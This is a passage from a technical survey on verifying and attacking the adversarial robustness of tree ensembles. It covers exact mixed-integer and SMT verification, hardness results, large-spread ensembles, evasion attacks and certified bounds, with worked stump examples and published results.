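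The tree correctly approves an applicant at (0.5, 0.7), but two nearby boxes lead to rejection. Lowering the age by 0.1 moves the applicant into one, and lowering the income by 0.4 moves the applicant into the other, so the minimum evasion distance is 0.1. If the attacker can't change the age, the distance is 0.4.

In general, let a leaf's box allow feature j to take values above lⱼ and up to uⱼ. The gap gⱼ is 0 if xⱼ is already in that interval, lⱼ − xⱼ if it is too low and xⱼ − uⱼ if it is too high. For a correctly classified example,

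r = min ‖g‖ₚ over all leaves with the wrong label

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes this method for the L-infinity norm. Writing out every box takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Keeping a running distance while walking down the tree can remove the dependence on the number of features, because each test narrows the box in one feature and so changes only one gap. Calzavara and colleagues (2023) extend the faster version to the other norms.

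### Why an ensemble is harder

Suppose three stumps vote on the point x = (0.55, 0.9), whose true class is 1. T1 votes for class 1 if x₁ is above 0.5, T2 if x₁ is below 0.6, and T3 if x₂ is above 0.6. All three vote for class 1, so the attacker has to flip two of them.

The attacker must flip two of the three trees to change the ensemble's prediction. T1 flips only if x₁ falls by 0.05 to 0.5, and T2 only if x₁ rises by 0.05 to 0.6. No input flips both, so the attacker must flip T3 and one of the other two. Flipping T3 takes a change of 0.30, so a budget of 0.05 is not enough.

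The thresholds divide the plane into six cells, few enough to check by hand.

| x₁ | x₂ | Votes for class 1 | Prediction | L-infinity distance from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | above 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | above 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| above 0.6 | above 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.05 |
| below 0.5 | below 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | below 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| above 0.6 | below 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

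The true L-infinity distance is 0.30, six times the estimate from the separate distances. Three stumps have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of leaves, two of which are impossible. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of those are impossible too, but a solver has to rule them out without listing them.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that no method can compute the exact worst case quickly for every tree ensemble unless P = NP. They showed that deciding whether a tree ensemble gives some input a positive score is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and it is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

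The proof turns an NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into trees. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the question is whether its variables can be set to make every clause true. Each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 counting as true. Each clause becomes a tree that tests its three variables in turn. The clause is false on only one path (a false, b true, c false in the example), which ends at a leaf worth −m, where m is the number of clauses. Every other leaf is worth +1.

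An input that satisfies all the clauses scores m, and an input that violates any clause scores at most (m − 1) − m = −1. The ensemble can therefore give a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution. The construction puts no limit on how far the attacker may move, so the difficulty does not depend on the choice of norm.

For boosted stumps, however, the difficulty of exact computation depends on the norm. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* computes the exact L-infinity result easily, because the attacker can move each feature independently by up to ε. The method finds the worst total the attacker can reach for each feature's stumps, then adds these totals. In the example, with votes worth +1 or −1 and a budget of 0.1, T1 and T2 together can't fall below 0 and T3 stays at +1, so the total is at least +1 and the prediction holds.

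An L1 or L2 attacker has to share one budget among the features. *On ℓₚ-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) proves that exact verification is then NP-complete even for stumps, by a reduction from the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit. The budget used to cross a threshold corresponds to an item's weight, and the resulting change in the score corresponds to its value.

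These results are about the hardest ensembles anyone could construct. Kantchelian and colleagues allow that the models people actually train may be much easier.

### The mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues find the minimum evasion distance with a mixed-integer linear program, which minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. Standard solvers use branch and bound. They first allow fractional values for those variables, which gives a lower bound on the minimum distance. Then they split the problem on a variable that has to be 0 or 1, and drop any branch whose lower bound is no better than the best solution so far.

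The program represents the altered input x′ by the outcomes of the trees' tests. Each test has a predicate variable p, which equals 1 if x′ is below the test's threshold and 0 if it is above. Trees that contain the same test share its variable. Each leaf has a leaf variable l, which equals 1 if x′ ends up in that leaf and 0 otherwise. The three stumps need three predicate variables and six leaf variables.

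| Stump | Predicate variable, 1 if true | Leaf if true (value) | Leaf if false (value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | p₁: x₁′ is below 0.5 | l₁ (−1) | l₂ (+1) |
| T2 | p₂: x₁′ is below 0.6 | l₃ (+1) | l₄ (−1) |
| T3 | p₃: x₂′ is below 0.6 | l₅ (−1) | l₆ (+1) |

The **predicate consistency** constraints keep tests on the same feature from contradicting each other. Anything below 0.5 is also below 0.6, so

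p₁ ≤ p₂

With more thresholds on a feature, the program sorts them and chains the inequalities.

The **leaf consistency** constraints make each tree choose exactly one leaf, the one its tests lead to:

l₁ + l₂ = 1,  l₃ + l₄ = 1,  l₅ + l₆ = 1

l₁ = p₁,  l₃ = p₂,  l₅ = p₃

In a deeper tree, the root's predicate variable still equals the sum of the leaf variables on its true side. A lower node needs inequalities because x′ may never reach it. Its predicate variable must be at least the sum of the leaf variables on its true side and at most 1 minus the sum on its false side. These constraints force the leaf variables to 0 or 1 once the predicates are fixed, so the program can declare the leaf variables as continuous and the solver doesn't need to branch on them.

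The **misclassification** constraint requires the total score to favor the wrong class:

−l₁ + l₂ + l₃ − l₄ − l₅ + l₆ ≤ 0

Replacing the leaf variables with predicates gives 1 − 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 2p₃ ≤ 0, or p₁ − p₂ + p₃ ≥ ½. Because p₁ can't exceed p₂, the inequality holds only if p₃ = 1 and p₁ = p₂. So T3 must flip and x₁′ must lie on the same side of both its thresholds, as the table of cells also showed.

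The objective is the size of the change. All values of a feature between two neighboring thresholds lead to the same prediction, so the smallest change that moves a feature into an interval stops at the nearer edge. Each feature therefore has only a few possible change sizes, and a weighted sum of its predicate variables can reproduce them. Here the first feature moves by 0.05(1 + p₁ − p₂), which is zero at the original values p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1. The second moves by 0.30p₃.

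| Norm | Quantity to minimize | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | (1 + p₁ − p₂) + p₃ | 2 |
| L1 | 0.05(1 + p₁ − p₂) + 0.30p₃ | 0.35 |
| L2, squared | 0.0025(1 + p₁ − p₂) + 0.09p₃ | 0.0925, so the distance is 0.304 |
| L-infinity | b, where 0.05(1 + p₁ − p₂) ≤ b and 0.30p₃ ≤ b | 0.30 |

The L-infinity norm requires the extra variable b because the largest change to any feature is not a linear expression. Minimizing b while keeping it at least as large as every feature's change minimizes that largest change.

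Without the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂, the solver would choose p₁ = 1, p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 0 and return an L-infinity distance of 0.10. That solution is impossible because it requires a number to be both below 0.5 and above 0.6.

Further linear constraints can restrict the attacker to inputs that make sense. If K yes-or-no features stand for the K possible values of one category, exactly one should be on. If pᵢ = 1 means that feature i is off, the constraint is p₁ + … + p_K = K − 1. The L0 objective can also give changes to some features more weight than changes to others.

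The exact computation still involves a small numerical tolerance. Kantchelian and colleagues add 0.0001 when a value has to go strictly past a threshold. This is negligible for images with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, but it would matter in some web-spam experiments, which use budgets of 0.0002.

### Fixed budgets and time-outs

Computing accuracy under attack at one budget only requires checking whether an attack of size at most ε exists, so a constraint on the size of the change can replace the objective of minimizing it. Gerlach and colleagues call this potentially much easier. The solver can stop at the first attack it finds, without proving that no smaller one exists. If there is no attack, it still has to rule out every possibility, but a small budget leaves fewer of them. In the example, a budget of 0.1 puts T3's threshold out of reach, so p₃ = 0. Misclassification then requires p₁ to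 exceed p₂, which is impossible, so the solver can rule out an attack without searching.

Chen and colleagues, in their verification paper, instead treat the two problems as equally complex, because a binary search over ε turns yes-or-no answers into a distance. Both descriptions are right. The yes-or-no problem is NP-complete, and a binary search requires solving it only a handful of times. For L-infinity the search can be exact, since the distance must equal the gap between one of the example's feature values and a threshold on that feature. With 1,000 such gaps, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find the right one. Finding ten answers is still more work than finding one, so a full robustness curve usually takes more computation than a score at a single budget.

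The solver may run out of time before it decides some examples. Let a be the share of test examples it has proved safe and u the share it has left undecided. Accuracy under attack then lies between a, which counts every undecided example as a failure, and a + u, which counts them all as safe. Leaving the undecided examples out is worse, because examples that are hard for the solver may differ from the rest.

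*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) reports the whole range of possible accuracy under attack. On web-spam data, with an L-infinity budget of 0.0008 and a limit of 10 seconds per example, ordinary boosted trees score between 61% and 97% (reported as 79% ± 18 points). A specially trained ensemble scores exactly 96%, so it could be ahead by as much as 35 points or behind by about 1 point. The ordinary trees could also score below the 70% that a constant answer would get.

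Giving an exact verifier more time helps only up to a point. In the 2023 paper by Calzavara and colleagues, the verifier SILVA left 190 of about 4,200 handwritten digits undecided after one minute each. Three minutes each reduced that to 166, and ten minutes resolved none of those 166.

Time-outs affect minimum distances differently. A solver that stops early has usually found some attack, but a smaller one may exist, so reporting the attack's size tends to make the model look more robust than it is. Kantchelian and colleagues had this problem with a hardened model of 1,000 trees in their comparison. The solver had not finished after a day, so they gave it a quickly computed attack as a starting point and reported the best one it found within an hour. The distances for that model are upper bounds, while those for their ordinary tree ensembles are exact.

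### Other exact methods

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula that may include arithmetic, and returns either values that make it true or "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist. The formula for an attack is true when x′ is within the budget and the ensemble misclassifies it. Any values the solver returns are therefore an attack, and a result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no attack exists within the budget. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) introduced VeriGB, which translates boosted trees into such formulas.

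The same approach can check other properties. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) writes each tree as nested if-then-else expressions and uses the solver Z3 to check whether models of earthquake ground movement obey physical rules. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the mixed-integer encoding by Kantchelian and colleagues to search for places where a small rise in one feature flips the output and a further small rise flips it back. Their tool finished within about an hour and a half for most of the models they tried, which had up to 1,000 trees of depth 8.

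Other methods work directly with the boxes. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents VoTE, a tool that starts with the region the attacker can reach and cuts it along the first tree's splits, then cuts the pieces along the second tree's, and so on. VoTE drops a combination of leaves as soon as its box is empty, and stops if it finds a box with the wrong prediction. It uses the same 32-bit arithmetic as the libraries that trained the models to avoid rounding discrepancies.

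*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* describes a later version that bounds the output before making a cut. For the three stumps at a budget of 0.1, T1 and T2 can each contribute −1 or +1 and T3 only +1, so the total is between −1 and 3, which doesn't determine the class. The method then cuts the region at T1's threshold. Below 0.5, the contributions are −1, +1 and +1, for a total of 1. Above 0.5, T1 and T3 contribute +1 each, so the total is at least 1 whatever T2 contributes. The total is positive on both sides, so one cut is enough to prove the point safe.

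The first version of VoTE was practical for up to about 25 trees on data with few features. In one case study, the models use six features to predict whether two vehicles will collide, and they are tested on 3,000 simulated cases. The table shows four of these models with an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted, 25 trees of depth 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% |
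| Random forest, 25 trees of depth 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% |
| Boosted, 20 trees of depth 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% |
| Random forest, 25 trees of depth 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% |

The model that is least accurate on clean data ranks first under attack, and a weak attack cannot explain this reversal. VoTE's checker tests only whether the prediction stays the same, not whether it is correct, so each model's true accuracy under attack may be lower than its score, by at most its clean error rate. Both shallow models beat both deep ones even after subtracting the full error rate. With two classes, always predicting the more common class is right at least half the time. Three of the four models do worse than that under attack, and the fourth can hardly do better.

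One can also search through the leaves themselves. Chen and colleagues draw a graph with a node for every leaf the attacker can reach, and connect two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, all the boxes have a point in common. This is because, on each feature, the highest lower end of the intervals is below the lowest upper end, so some value lies in all of them. So if a set has one leaf from each tree and every pair is connected, some input reaches all of those leaves. In the three-stump example, T1's leaf for values below 0.5 is not connected to T2's leaf for values above 0.6.

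With K trees of at most n leaves each and d features, searching the graph takes time of order nᴷ or (2Kn)ᵈ, whichever is smaller. When d is fixed, the second expression is polynomial in the size of the ensemble, so a large forest on three or four features may be easier to search than one on hundreds.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, search this graph with a tool called Veritas, which looks for the reachable input that pushes the score furthest toward the wrong class. Veritas picks leaves one tree at a time. It estimates the final score of each partial combination by adding to the score so far the value of the attacker's best leaf in each remaining tree, considering only leaves compatible with those already chosen. This estimate never understates how far the attacker can push the score. Veritas always extends the combination with the best estimate,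 so the first one it completes is the worst case.

If the search runs out of time, the best remaining estimate still limits what any attack could achieve, and may be enough to prove the example safe. A variant that gives less weight to the estimates reaches complete combinations sooner, each of which corresponds to a concrete input. On a 50-tree digit classifier, Veritas proved its distance optimal in 99% of 1,260 trials. For large ensembles, Chen and colleagues use the same graph to bound the distance instead of computing it exactly.

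### Ensembles that are easy to verify

The three stumps were awkward because T1 and T2 have nearby thresholds on the same feature. In the 2023 paper, Calzavara and colleagues train forests in which this can't happen. They call a forest large-spread for budget k if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart.

To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker with budget k could push feature value x across threshold v in one tree and also, perhaps by a different change, across threshold v′ in another. Both thresholds would have to be within k of x, and so

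|v − v′| ≤ |v − x| + |x − v′| ≤ 2k

which contradicts the definition. Each feature of a given example can therefore affect at most one tree. The cheapest attacks on different trees alter different features, so the attacker can add them together without one undoing another. (An L0 attacker can move a feature any distance, so the trees must not share features at all.)

Verification then only requires running the single-tree algorithm on each tree to find its distance. For a majority vote of m trees, with m odd, an attack must change the (m + 1)/2 trees with the smallest distances. Because the changes affect separate features, their combined size is the largest of these distances in L-infinity, their sum in L0 and L1, and the square root of the sum of their squares in L2. An attack exists exactly when this combined size is at most k. The running time is O(N + m log m), where N is the total number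 of nodes.

The shortcut is valid only for budgets up to half the actual spread. If T2's threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.8, it is 0.3 away from T1's, so the shortcut is exact for budgets below 0.15. At 0.10 it correctly finds that only T1 can flip. At 0.25 it would count both T1 and T2 as flipped, though no value is both below 0.5 and above 0.8. The first part of a large-spread forest's robustness curve therefore takes little computation, while the rest is as hard to compute as for any other forest.

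Ordinary training doesn't give forests this property. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained with scikit-learn, any two trees were enough to violate it, because the trees reused the same important features and often the same thresholds. Their algorithm trains more trees than it needs, picks those with the fewest conflicts, and moves the remaining conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. Moving a threshold from its learned position can reduce accuracy, and the loss tends to grow with k. In most of their tests, clean accuracy fell by at most 3 points. The table shows their larger forests, with 101 trees of depth up to 6, at the highest L-infinity budget for each dataset.

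| Dataset and budget | Clean, ordinary | Clean, large-spread | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 67% ± 5 | 94% |
| Clothing images, 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 51% ± 1 | 89% |
| Malware (REWEMA), 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam, 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the digits, the restriction does not reduce clean accuracy, and it greatly improves accuracy under attack even though the training does not directly optimize for robustness. On the malware data, the ordinary forest is 10 points ahead without an attack but 10 points behind at a budget of 0.015. On web spam, the restriction lowers clean accuracy by 9 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 1 point, so its main benefit there is that the score under attack can be computed exactly.

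The worst case is harder to compute for boosted trees because their leaves have different values, so an attack can change a tree's score by different amounts instead of just flipping its vote. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues' 2024 paper, adding 1 to one feature raises a tree's score from 0.2 to 0.3, while adding 5 to another raises it to 0.8. The better use of the attacker's budget depends on the score changes available in the other trees.

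An L-infinity attacker doesn't have to divide the budget among features, because the limit applies to each feature separately. In each tree of a large-spread ensemble, the attacker can therefore pick the reachable leaf that helps most, and the attack succeeds if the combined gain changes the prediction. Checking this takes time proportional to the number of nodes. For L0, L1 and L2, the attacker again faces a knapsack problem, and the paper proves that verification remains NP-hard even for large-spread boosted trees.

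The L0 case is still manageable in practice. The method fills in a table whose entry for i and q is the largest gain available from the first i trees with q changed features, where q runs up to the budget. The table is small because realistic attackers change few features. For L1 and L2, the method first has to convert distances to whole numbers. It rounds distances down and the budget up, which overestimates the attacker's reach, so it misses no attacks but raises some false alarms.

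To train these models, the 2024 paper modifies LightGBM, a popular boosting library, so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those of earlier trees. This reduces accuracy less than adjusting a finished forest does, probably because each boosted tree can compensate for the weaknesses of earlier trees. For L-infinity attackers, clean accuracy matches that of ordinary boosted trees on all three datasets, and for L0 and L1 attackers it drops by at most 3 points.

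The large-spread models are not always more accurate under attack. On the clothing images, they lead ordinary boosted trees by 89% to 87% at an L1 budget of 0.05 and by 83% to 81% at 0.10, but trail by 66% to 72% at 0.15. The large-spread ensemble is a new one at each budget, so these figures don't show how a single large-spread model's accuracy changes as the budget grows. The paper attributes such losses to the large-spread models being noticeably smaller than the ordinary ones. It suggests choosing their size by accuracy under attack instead of clean accuracy, which fast verification makes practical.

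## Bounding the worst case with attacks and certificates

When exact search takes too long, cheaper methods can still limit the answer from both sides. An attack searches for a damaging change, and each one it finds proves that an example fails. A certificate proves that no permitted change does any damage, though most fast certificate methods miss some of the safe examples. For any model, norm and budget, therefore,

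certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ empirical accuracy under attack

The width of this bracket is the share of examples that the certificate could not prove safe and the attacks could not break.

### Ranking two models from their brackets

Suppose someone tests two forests, P and Q, at the same budget and on the same examples, first with a weak attack and then with a stronger one.

| | Certified | Under the weak attack | Under the stronger attack |
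|---|---|---|---|
| Forest P | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Forest Q | 48% | 74% | 58% |

After the weak attack, Q seems to be ahead, but P's true accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 62% to 71% and Q's anywhere from 48% to 74%, so either model could rank first. The stronger attack lowers Q's upper bound to 58%, which is below P's lower bound of 62%, so P is ahead by at least four points.

The proof uses only P's certificate and the attack on Q. Attacking both models, however hard, can never prove which ranks higher, because attacks give only upper bounds on accuracy under attack, and certifying both can't prove it either, because certificates give only lower bounds. The majority-class baseline is an exception. It always predicts the same class, so its accuracy under attack is known exactly, and an attack alone can prove that another model does worse.

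Running several attacks narrows the gap between the attack and certificate bounds if an example counts as failed when any attack succeeds. These bounds apply only to the examples tested, and the sampling margins discussed earlier add further uncertainty.

### How attacks search a staircase

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* searches over boxes instead of points. Each box contains the inputs that reach the same list of leaves, one per tree. These inputs all get the same prediction, and the one closest to the original input is easy to compute. The search starts from a misclassified input, which may be far from the original. At each step it considers the boxes that differ from the current one in a single tree's leaf, drops those that are empty or correctly classified, and moves to the one closest to the original. It stops when none is closer than the current box. The attack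 runs this search from 20 random starts and keeps the closest misclassified input it finds.

The number of neighbors stays manageable because the input can only get closer by crossing a threshold that currently blocks it, and few trees have such a threshold. On a digit classifier with 400 trees, the search examines about 370 neighbors per step and stops after about 160 steps.

Attacks that follow the decision boundary, such as HopSkipJump and SignOPT, need only the predicted label and start from a misclassified input. They find the boundary by binary search along the line to the original input, use random samples around that point to choose a direction, take a step, and repeat. A tree ensemble's boundary is shaped like a staircase, so reaching a closer point on it often requires first moving farther from the original to get around a corner. An attack that accepts only improvements gets stuck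 there. Moving the input to a different leaf in one tree can change several features at once and so cut across the corner.

Square Attack and a similar method, Cube, use a cruder random search. They change some randomly chosen features, typically by the full budget, and keep the change if the model's score for the correct class falls. They need scores rather than just labels, but they don't need a gradient, and their large changes have a fair chance of crossing a threshold.

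The size of these methods' error depends on the model. The table shows the same paper's average L-infinity distances on handwritten digits for ordinary boosted trees and boosted trees trained to resist attacks.

| Method | Ordinary trees | Robustly trained trees | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3 |
| Leaf search | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 |
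| Exact solver | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 |

The ratios are approximate because the samples differ in size, but HopSkipJump overstates the robust model's distances by a factor of about 1.4 and the ordinary model's by a factor of about 8. If an attack overstates every distance by a factor c, its result at budget ε is the model's accuracy at budget ε/c. A HopSkipJump test at 0.1 would then show the robust model's accuracy at a budget of about 0.07 and the ordinary model's at a budget of about 0.012. Every method in the table still ranks the robust model first because the gap between the models is so large, but this bias might change the ranking if the gap were narrower.

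The same problem affects comparisons between forests and boosting. For L2 distances on the digits, leaf search matches the exact solver on an ordinary random forest but overstates the distance by 67% on ordinary boosted trees, so using it on both makes the boosted model look more robust than it is. No method is consistently second best, either. Cube beats both boundary attacks on the digits, but on breast-cancer data it finds an average distance of 0.530, compared with about 0.26 for the boundary attacks and an exact value of 0.222.

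Attacks that estimate gradients can fail on tree ensembles. ZOO, an attack designed for neural networks, raises one feature by a small amount δ, divides the resulting change in the model's loss by δ, and does the same for the other features. It uses these quotients as a gradient estimate to decide how to move the input. In a tree ensemble, each quotient is zero unless the change of δ crosses a threshold, so the attack can fail even when the model is not robust.

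### XGBoost and random forests under three attacks

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* trains a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of four security datasets: phishing pages, two collections of ordinary network traffic (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT), and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021). It runs ZOO and Square Attack on 300 test examples per dataset and HopSkipJump on 120. The attacker may change every feature by up to a set budget, and the study measures accuracy at ten budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations.

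It summarizes each curve with a robustness index, the average accuracy over that range of budgets:

RI = (1/0.3) · ∫₀^0.3 A(ε) dε

This index is the capped area described earlier, divided by the cap. The study has only empirical accuracies to use for A(ε), so each index is an upper bound on the true value, apart from a small error from interpolating between the ten budgets.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | RI, ZOO | RI, Square | RI, HopSkipJump |
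|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
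| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data the order of the two models changes with the attack. XGBoost leads by 0.980 to 0.915 under ZOO, and the random forest leads by 0.793 to 0.362 under Square Attack. The lead also changes between these two attacks on NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, though the forest's margins under Square Attack are only 0.022 and 0.054. On UNSW-NB15 XGBoost leads under both, while HopSkipJump puts the forest first. (Two passages of the paper's text give the forest's ZOO index there as 0.949, which would put the forest first under ZOO too. A separate table has 0.809, so 0.806 is probably the right figure.)

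The attacks used different numbers of queries, but this can't explain ZOO's failure on the phishing data. ZOO uses 20(d + 1) queries per budget on data with d features, or 980 for the 48 phishing features, while Square Attack uses 150. HopSkipJump runs eight rounds with 20 samples each, which is little for data with dozens of features, and a longer run would probably lower the accuracy measured under it.

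Two further experiments vary ZOO's effort. In the first, ZOO probes between 12% and 100% of the features. XGBoost's index on the phishing data stays at 0.970, while the forest's falls from 0.957 to 0.926. In the second, ZOO takes between 20 and 200 steps. XGBoost's index stays at 0.920, while the forest's falls from 0.843 to 0.820. On UNSW-NB15, probing more features lowers XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, which is still far above its 0.299 under Square Attack. Giving ZOO more queries is evidently not enough to find the worst case.

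Random forests and XGBoost both have piecewise-constant output, although the paper concludes that this property defeats ZOO on XGBoost and that averaging gives the random forest a smoother surface. The number of steps is a likelier explanation for the difference. The forests in this study have deeper trees than the XGBoost models on every dataset, up to depth 12 against 6, so they probably have more thresholds for a short probe to cross. Varying the probe's length would be the natural way to test this, but neither experiment does so.

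Each index in the table comes from a single run. The paper repeats one comparison, the gap between XGBoost's ZOO and Square Attack scores, with five random seeds. The average gap ranges from 0.534 to 0.575 across the four datasets, with standard deviations of at most 0.035, so the disagreement between the attacks holds across seeds. The repeated runs are weaker evidence about which model is better, because they cover only XGBoost. A second set of phishing results in the paper gives the forest 0.769 and XGBoost 0.372 under Square Attack, which suggests that the large gap between the models on that dataset is not due to chance. The difference of 0.001 under HopSkipJump on NF-ToN-IoT is too small to rank the models.

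Even the phishing result doesn't prove that the forest is more robust than XGBoost. XGBoost's index is at most 0.362 and the forest's is at most 0.793, so the forest's could still be lower. Proving that the forest is more robust would require certifying that its index is above 0.362. The comparison with a baseline that always predicts the majority class is more conclusive. Each dataset has two classes, so that baseline has an index of at least 0.5, and Square Attack pushes seven of the eight models below 0.5. The exception is the forest on the phishing data, though the forest on HIKARI-2021 is only just below, at 0.492.

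The phishing attacks also may not correspond to real pages. The paper describes the features as taking two or three values. The two values of a yes-or-no feature are at least two standard deviations apart, so a change of 0.3 can only produce a value in between, which no real page has. Whether such a change flips a tree's output depends on where the training library placed the threshold between the two values, which makes no difference on real pages. The threshold placement could explain part of the gap between the two models.

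### Certificates from separate trees and from groups

The simplest certificate gives the attacker the worst reachable leaf in every tree, even if no single input reaches all of those leaves. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* writes it for a label y of +1 or −1 and trees f₁ to f_T:

min over δ of Σₜ y·fₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ min over δ of y·fₜ(x + δ)

Both minima run over the permitted changes δ. If the right-hand side is positive, the prediction is correct under every permitted change. If it is zero or negative, the example may or may not be safe. The computation checks only each tree's reachable leaves, so it takes time proportional to the number of leaves.

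The bound is tight when the trees' worst leaves are compatible and loose otherwise. For the three stumps used earlier, the bound is computed as if T1 and T2 both flip, but no single input can flip both. It therefore certifies the example only for budgets below 0.05, rather than below 0.30.

In their verification paper, Chen and colleagues remove some of these impossible combinations by putting trees into small groups. Within each group, the method lists every combination of reachable leaves whose boxes overlap (a clique in the graph of compatible leaves) and takes the worst one, then adds up these worst cases across groups. If T1 and T2 form a group, at most one of them can flip, so their two votes sum to at least 0. At a budget of 0.1, T3 can't flip and adds 1, so the total is positive and the example is certified. Here the method recovers the full distance of 0.30.

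The result depends on which trees share a group. Pairing T1 with T3 and leaving T2 alone would miss the conflict, and the bound would not improve. Merging the groups again, level by level, removes more conflicts, and the bound is exact once all trees are in one group. Merging all the trees can take too long, so in practice the method stops after a level or two.

That is often enough to get close to the exact value. On nine datasets, the average certified L-infinity distance was between 66% (web spam) and 100% (digits) of the exact value for ordinary boosted trees, and between 70% and 100% for robustly trained trees. The method is also much faster, taking 1.3 seconds per example on the physics dataset HIGGS, where the mixed-integer program took 68 minutes. Letting that program's yes-or-no variables take fractional values did much worse. On robustly trained digit classifiers, it certified an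 average distance of 0.019, compared with 0.253 from the groups and an exact value of 0.264, and took almost as long as the exact method.

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* mostly uses the models from this paper, so the two sets of results approximately bracket the mean distance. The grouped certificate gives the lower end and leaf search gives the upper end.

| Dataset | Ordinary boosted trees | Robustly trained boosted trees |
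|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.011 to 0.029 | 0.253 to 0.290 |
| Clothing images | 0.012 to 0.028 | 0.071 to 0.095 |
| Web spam | 0.0005 to 0.001 | 0.011 to 0.017 |
| Covertype (forestry) | 0.022 to 0.032 | 0.032 to 0.047 |
| HIGGS | 0.0022 to 0.004 | 0.0063 to 0.010 |

The brackets are far apart for four of the datasets and just touch for Covertype, so the order of the mean distances would be clear without an exact solver. However, the certificates and attacks used different test samples, which can matter. On ijcnn1, the robust model's certified mean is 0.032 and its attack mean is 0.025, which would be impossible on the same examples. A certificate above an attack always indicates a mismatch, and a bracket used to settle a ranking should come from one set of examples.

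Veritas, the search tool from Devos and colleagues, can supply both an upper and a lower bound in one run. In 12,600 calculations on digits, with ten seconds allowed for each, its bound on the model's output was always better than the grouped method's, but the improvement changed the final certified distance in only 15.5% of cases. Digits with small budgets are an easy setting, though. With randomly generated constraints, some of which left nearly all leaves reachable, the upper and lower bounds from Veritas were within 50% of each other in more than 95% of problems on three datasets and in 69% on HIGGS, compared with between 3% and 11% for the grouped method.

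Abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, runs a program on a simple description of many inputs, such as an interval for each feature, and computes a set that is sure to contain every possible output. At each test in a tree, the description follows one branch if the interval lies on one side of the threshold, and both branches if the threshold cuts the interval. Adding up the lowest outputs of the trees then gives exactly the tree-by-tree bound, which ignores conflicts between trees. Cutting the intervals into smaller pieces, as the later version of VoTE does, restores the lost precision but takes more computation. SILVA, the verifier that timed out on some digits in the experiments described earlier, uses abstract interpretation.

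### Voting with separate features

Another way to get certificates is to train the forest so that few trees share a feature. Calzavara and colleagues (2020) do this for an L0 attacker who can change up to b features. They split the features at random into 2b + 1 groups of about equal size and train one tree on each group. Each changed feature affects only one tree, so b changes flip at most b votes.

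Suppose 11 such trees vote 9 to 2 for the correct class. Changing three features can make the vote 6 to 5 at worst, which is still correct, but changing four can make it 5 to 6. This example is therefore only certain to survive b = 3, even though the forest's design value of b is 5 with 11 groups. The design guarantees that a majority of the trees keep their votes, but the forest can still fail if some of those votes were wrong before the attack.

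Splitting the features also leaves each tree with less information, so the method repeats the random split r times and combines all r(2b + 1) trees. Changing b features can affect at most rb of these trees. The table shows exact results on spam data, where always predicting the same class scores 60.6%. Each forest has about 100 trees, and in the second row's forest each tree uses a random 20% of the features.

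| Forest | No change | 1 feature changed | 2 features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random forest | 96% | 58% | 18% |
| Random feature subsets | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Partitioned for b = 1 | 93% | 81% | 34% |
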